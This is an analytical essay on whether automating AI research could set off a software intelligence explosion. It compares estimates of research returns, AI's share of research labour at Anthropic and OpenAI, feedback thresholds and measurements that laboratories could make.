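Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from estimates of r between 1 and 4 that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also from Forethought, then simulates the process. Tadepalli describes their model as using the standard idea production function and starting once AI has fully automated AI research. Their central value for r is 1.2, taken from computer vision, and their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

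A range with those ends, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, has its midpoint at exactly 1.2 and puts about 58% of draws above 1. Any probability of runaway progress from such a simulation depends heavily on the chosen ends of the range, and it applies only if full automation happens.

The equation shows how much the range matters. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, λ is 0.5, and software at first triples each year.

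| Returns to software research | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | About 210 years | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 6.3 years | Steady tripling |
| 1.2 | 4.8 years | Singularity after about 11 years |
| 3.6 | 2.3 years | Singularity after about 2.5 years |

The time to a 1,000-fold gain differs by a factor of about 90 between the two ends of the range for r. But it falls only from six years to two as r rises from 1 to 3.6, so the most valuable measurement would settle whether r is below 1.

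### Would AI researchers face milder diminishing returns?

Ekerdt and Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession expanded. Their argument led MacAskill and Moorhouse to expect a higher λ for AI, but it also affects estimates of r. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, a count of researchers overstates how fast research effort grew, and estimates of r that divide by that growth rate would be too low.

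For example, if measured American research effort grew by 4% a year while researchers' average ability fell by 1% a year, true effort grew by only 3% a year. With TFP growth of 1.3%, r is 0.43 instead of 0.32. The higher value would apply to copies of an AI system.

The correction barely changes the uniform automation threshold of Davidson and colleagues. Raising general returns to 0.43 lowers the threshold from 13.3% to 13.0%, because general research has a small weight. The correction matters more for software, where the estimates of returns are close to 1. Tadepalli calculates efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing progress by staff growth at the leading laboratories. If the average ability of those staff had fallen by 10% a year, the returns would be about 1.2.

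Nobody has shown that the average ability of AI researchers fell. Rising pay may have drawn more capable people into AI, in which case the correction goes the other way. Identical copies of one AI system might also repeat one another's work more than a varied group of people would, which would lower λ.

### AI's share of research

In the growth models, f is the share of research labour costs that goes to AI. The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which reports that Claude, the company's AI system, wrote over 80% of the code merged into its software in May 2026. Claude's share of merged code was under 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

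AI's share of code can differ from its share of research tasks for two reasons. First, writing code is only part of research, since researchers also decide what to try and interpret the results. Second, people produce more code when it takes less effort to write. At Anthropic, merged code per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% is still about 1.6 times what an engineer produced before. Taken at face value, these figures mean AI's share could pass 80% without engineers writing less code than before.

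Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If the other inputs to a release stayed the same, the task formula reproduces those two numbers when coding makes up about a quarter of the cost (σ = 1) or a little over a third (σ = 0.5), so most of the cost would lie outside coding.

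Anthropic's newer measure is closer to f. In a September 2026 post, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Tadepalli describes a catalogue by Favaro and Wright (2026) that sorts the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time it takes and rates how far AI has automated it. Staff time is a reasonable approximation to labour costs. But the company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads, so some of the labour cost remains. Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or how much labour cost remains.

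Even if all 26% counted as f and r were 1, feedback from software research alone would have a strength of 0.26, below the threshold of 1. If computing for experiments accounts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed, the strength falls to about 0.09. This fits with Anthropic's finding that AI has not brought a sustained doubling of the company's progress.

Spending may be a better guide than code, because the models define f in terms of cost. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily use of AI rising from close to $0 in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If a researcher costs $3,000 a working day, $600 is a sixth of the combined cost of person and AI. The $3,000 is an assumption,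 which a laboratory could quickly replace with the real number.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and his co-authors avoid f altogether. They ask how much a slightly better AI model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(returns to research) × (research gain per capability point) × (capability points per unit of software progress) > 1

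They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past models scored about 6.5 points higher for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect. With returns of 1, their threshold is 1/6.5, or about a 15% gain in research per point.

The estimate of how far current models are from sustaining the acceleration is based on the 16-point increase in score from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spread over those 16 points, a fourfold gain gives an estimate of 9% per point. Sustaining the acceleration would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same points.

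The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which works out to only 2% to 4% per point. The comparison is loose because those workers did not all use the same models. Research also speeds up less than the people doing it, because much of a laboratory's budget goes to computing. The lower productivity estimate and the share spent on computing both strengthen the conclusion that feedback is still too weak.

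Other uncertainties weaken it. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, the returns are 2.1 and the required gain per point drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. That estimate is also an average over 16 points, which hides any recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%. In a METR note (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

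The paper also derives the research gain per capability point from spending. It estimates that one more point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The research gain is that percentage times the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even at 30%, reaching the required gain would take a share of about 50%, and at 15% it would take the entire budget. The paper reports finding no data on this share. If salaries are as assumed above and two thirds of the rest of the budget goes to experiments, $600 a day would be a share of about 6%. The share may be rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July that the fraction of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

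### Why a measured acceleration might not last

Even if AI measurably speeds up research today, the gains may not continue, because AI may first speed up the parts of research that are easiest for it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people, so its early contribution can look impressive and then stop.

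The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to shorten the training of a small language model, offers a way to compare the research contributions of people and AI. Over 82 improvements, contestants made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* (2026) reports METR's estimate that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and had them start from a highly optimised version. They have made only small contributions so far. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, but the method measures people and AI on the same scale, which the percentages of code do not.

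*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes two further ways the feedback could weaken. Some algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop benefiting from them. AI could also become much better at narrow, easily checked work such as optimising code without getting much better at the messier tasks that most output depends on. Software research would then speed up, but economic growth would not. The growth models leave this out, because they treat each gain in AI software as extra labour in every sector where AI works.

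### Measurements that would separate the models

In Tadepalli's model of whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of simulations in the fastest fifth.

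The table gives the values that different models or estimates imply for this rate and for three other quantities that laboratories could measure.

| Measurement | Implied values |
|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software efficiency when research effort triples each year | GATE 1.6-fold (if spending triples); chess 2.5-fold; Davidson and colleagues 3-fold; Forethought's central value 3.7-fold; paper counts for language models 8-fold |
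| Immediate speed-up of software progress after a tenfold rise in research effort | GATE 1.4 times; chess 2.5 times; MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ 5.6 times; λ of 1, 10 times |
| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that people do | Jones and Tonetti 1.7% (private business) or 4.2% (computers); GATE 10.7% with 30% automated; Tadepalli 69%, for AI research only |
| Gain in research from ten times the researchers on the same computing | None if σ is near zero; 1.4 times at 0.5; 2.2 times at 1; 3.2 times at 2.58 |

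Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, which includes every value in the first row. Most of the missing data are training compute figures for models released since 2024, which the companies know and could disclose.

The surge in AI use at OpenAI and Anthropic could provide the measurement in the second row. If the extra AI labour has raised research effort tenfold, software progress should have sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 10, depending on λ. But a laboratory can't interpret the result without knowing how much research effort its extra spending bought, and there is no agreed way to measure that effort yet.

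Anthropic's index provides a rough first estimate for the third row. The share of work that Claude does not lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, a rate of about 44% a year. That is much closer to Tadepalli's rate for AI research than to the historical pace of the wider economy. But the index covers only six months at one company, at the start of the process and with people still supervising, so it is weak evidence about the last and hardest tasks.

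Cunningham and his co-authors suggest a survey of research managers that would be relevant to the fourth row, but it asks about doubling the staff, which is too small a change. If computing takes two thirds of the budget, the predicted gain is 1.2 times with σ at 0.5, 1.26 times with σ at 1 and 1.3 times with σ at 2.58, and no manager can guess that precisely. With ten times the researchers, the predictions differ enough for managers to tell them apart. Cunningham and his co-authors also propose a randomised experiment, which AI agents would make affordable at that scale, since a laboratory can deploy ten times as many agents without hiring anyone.
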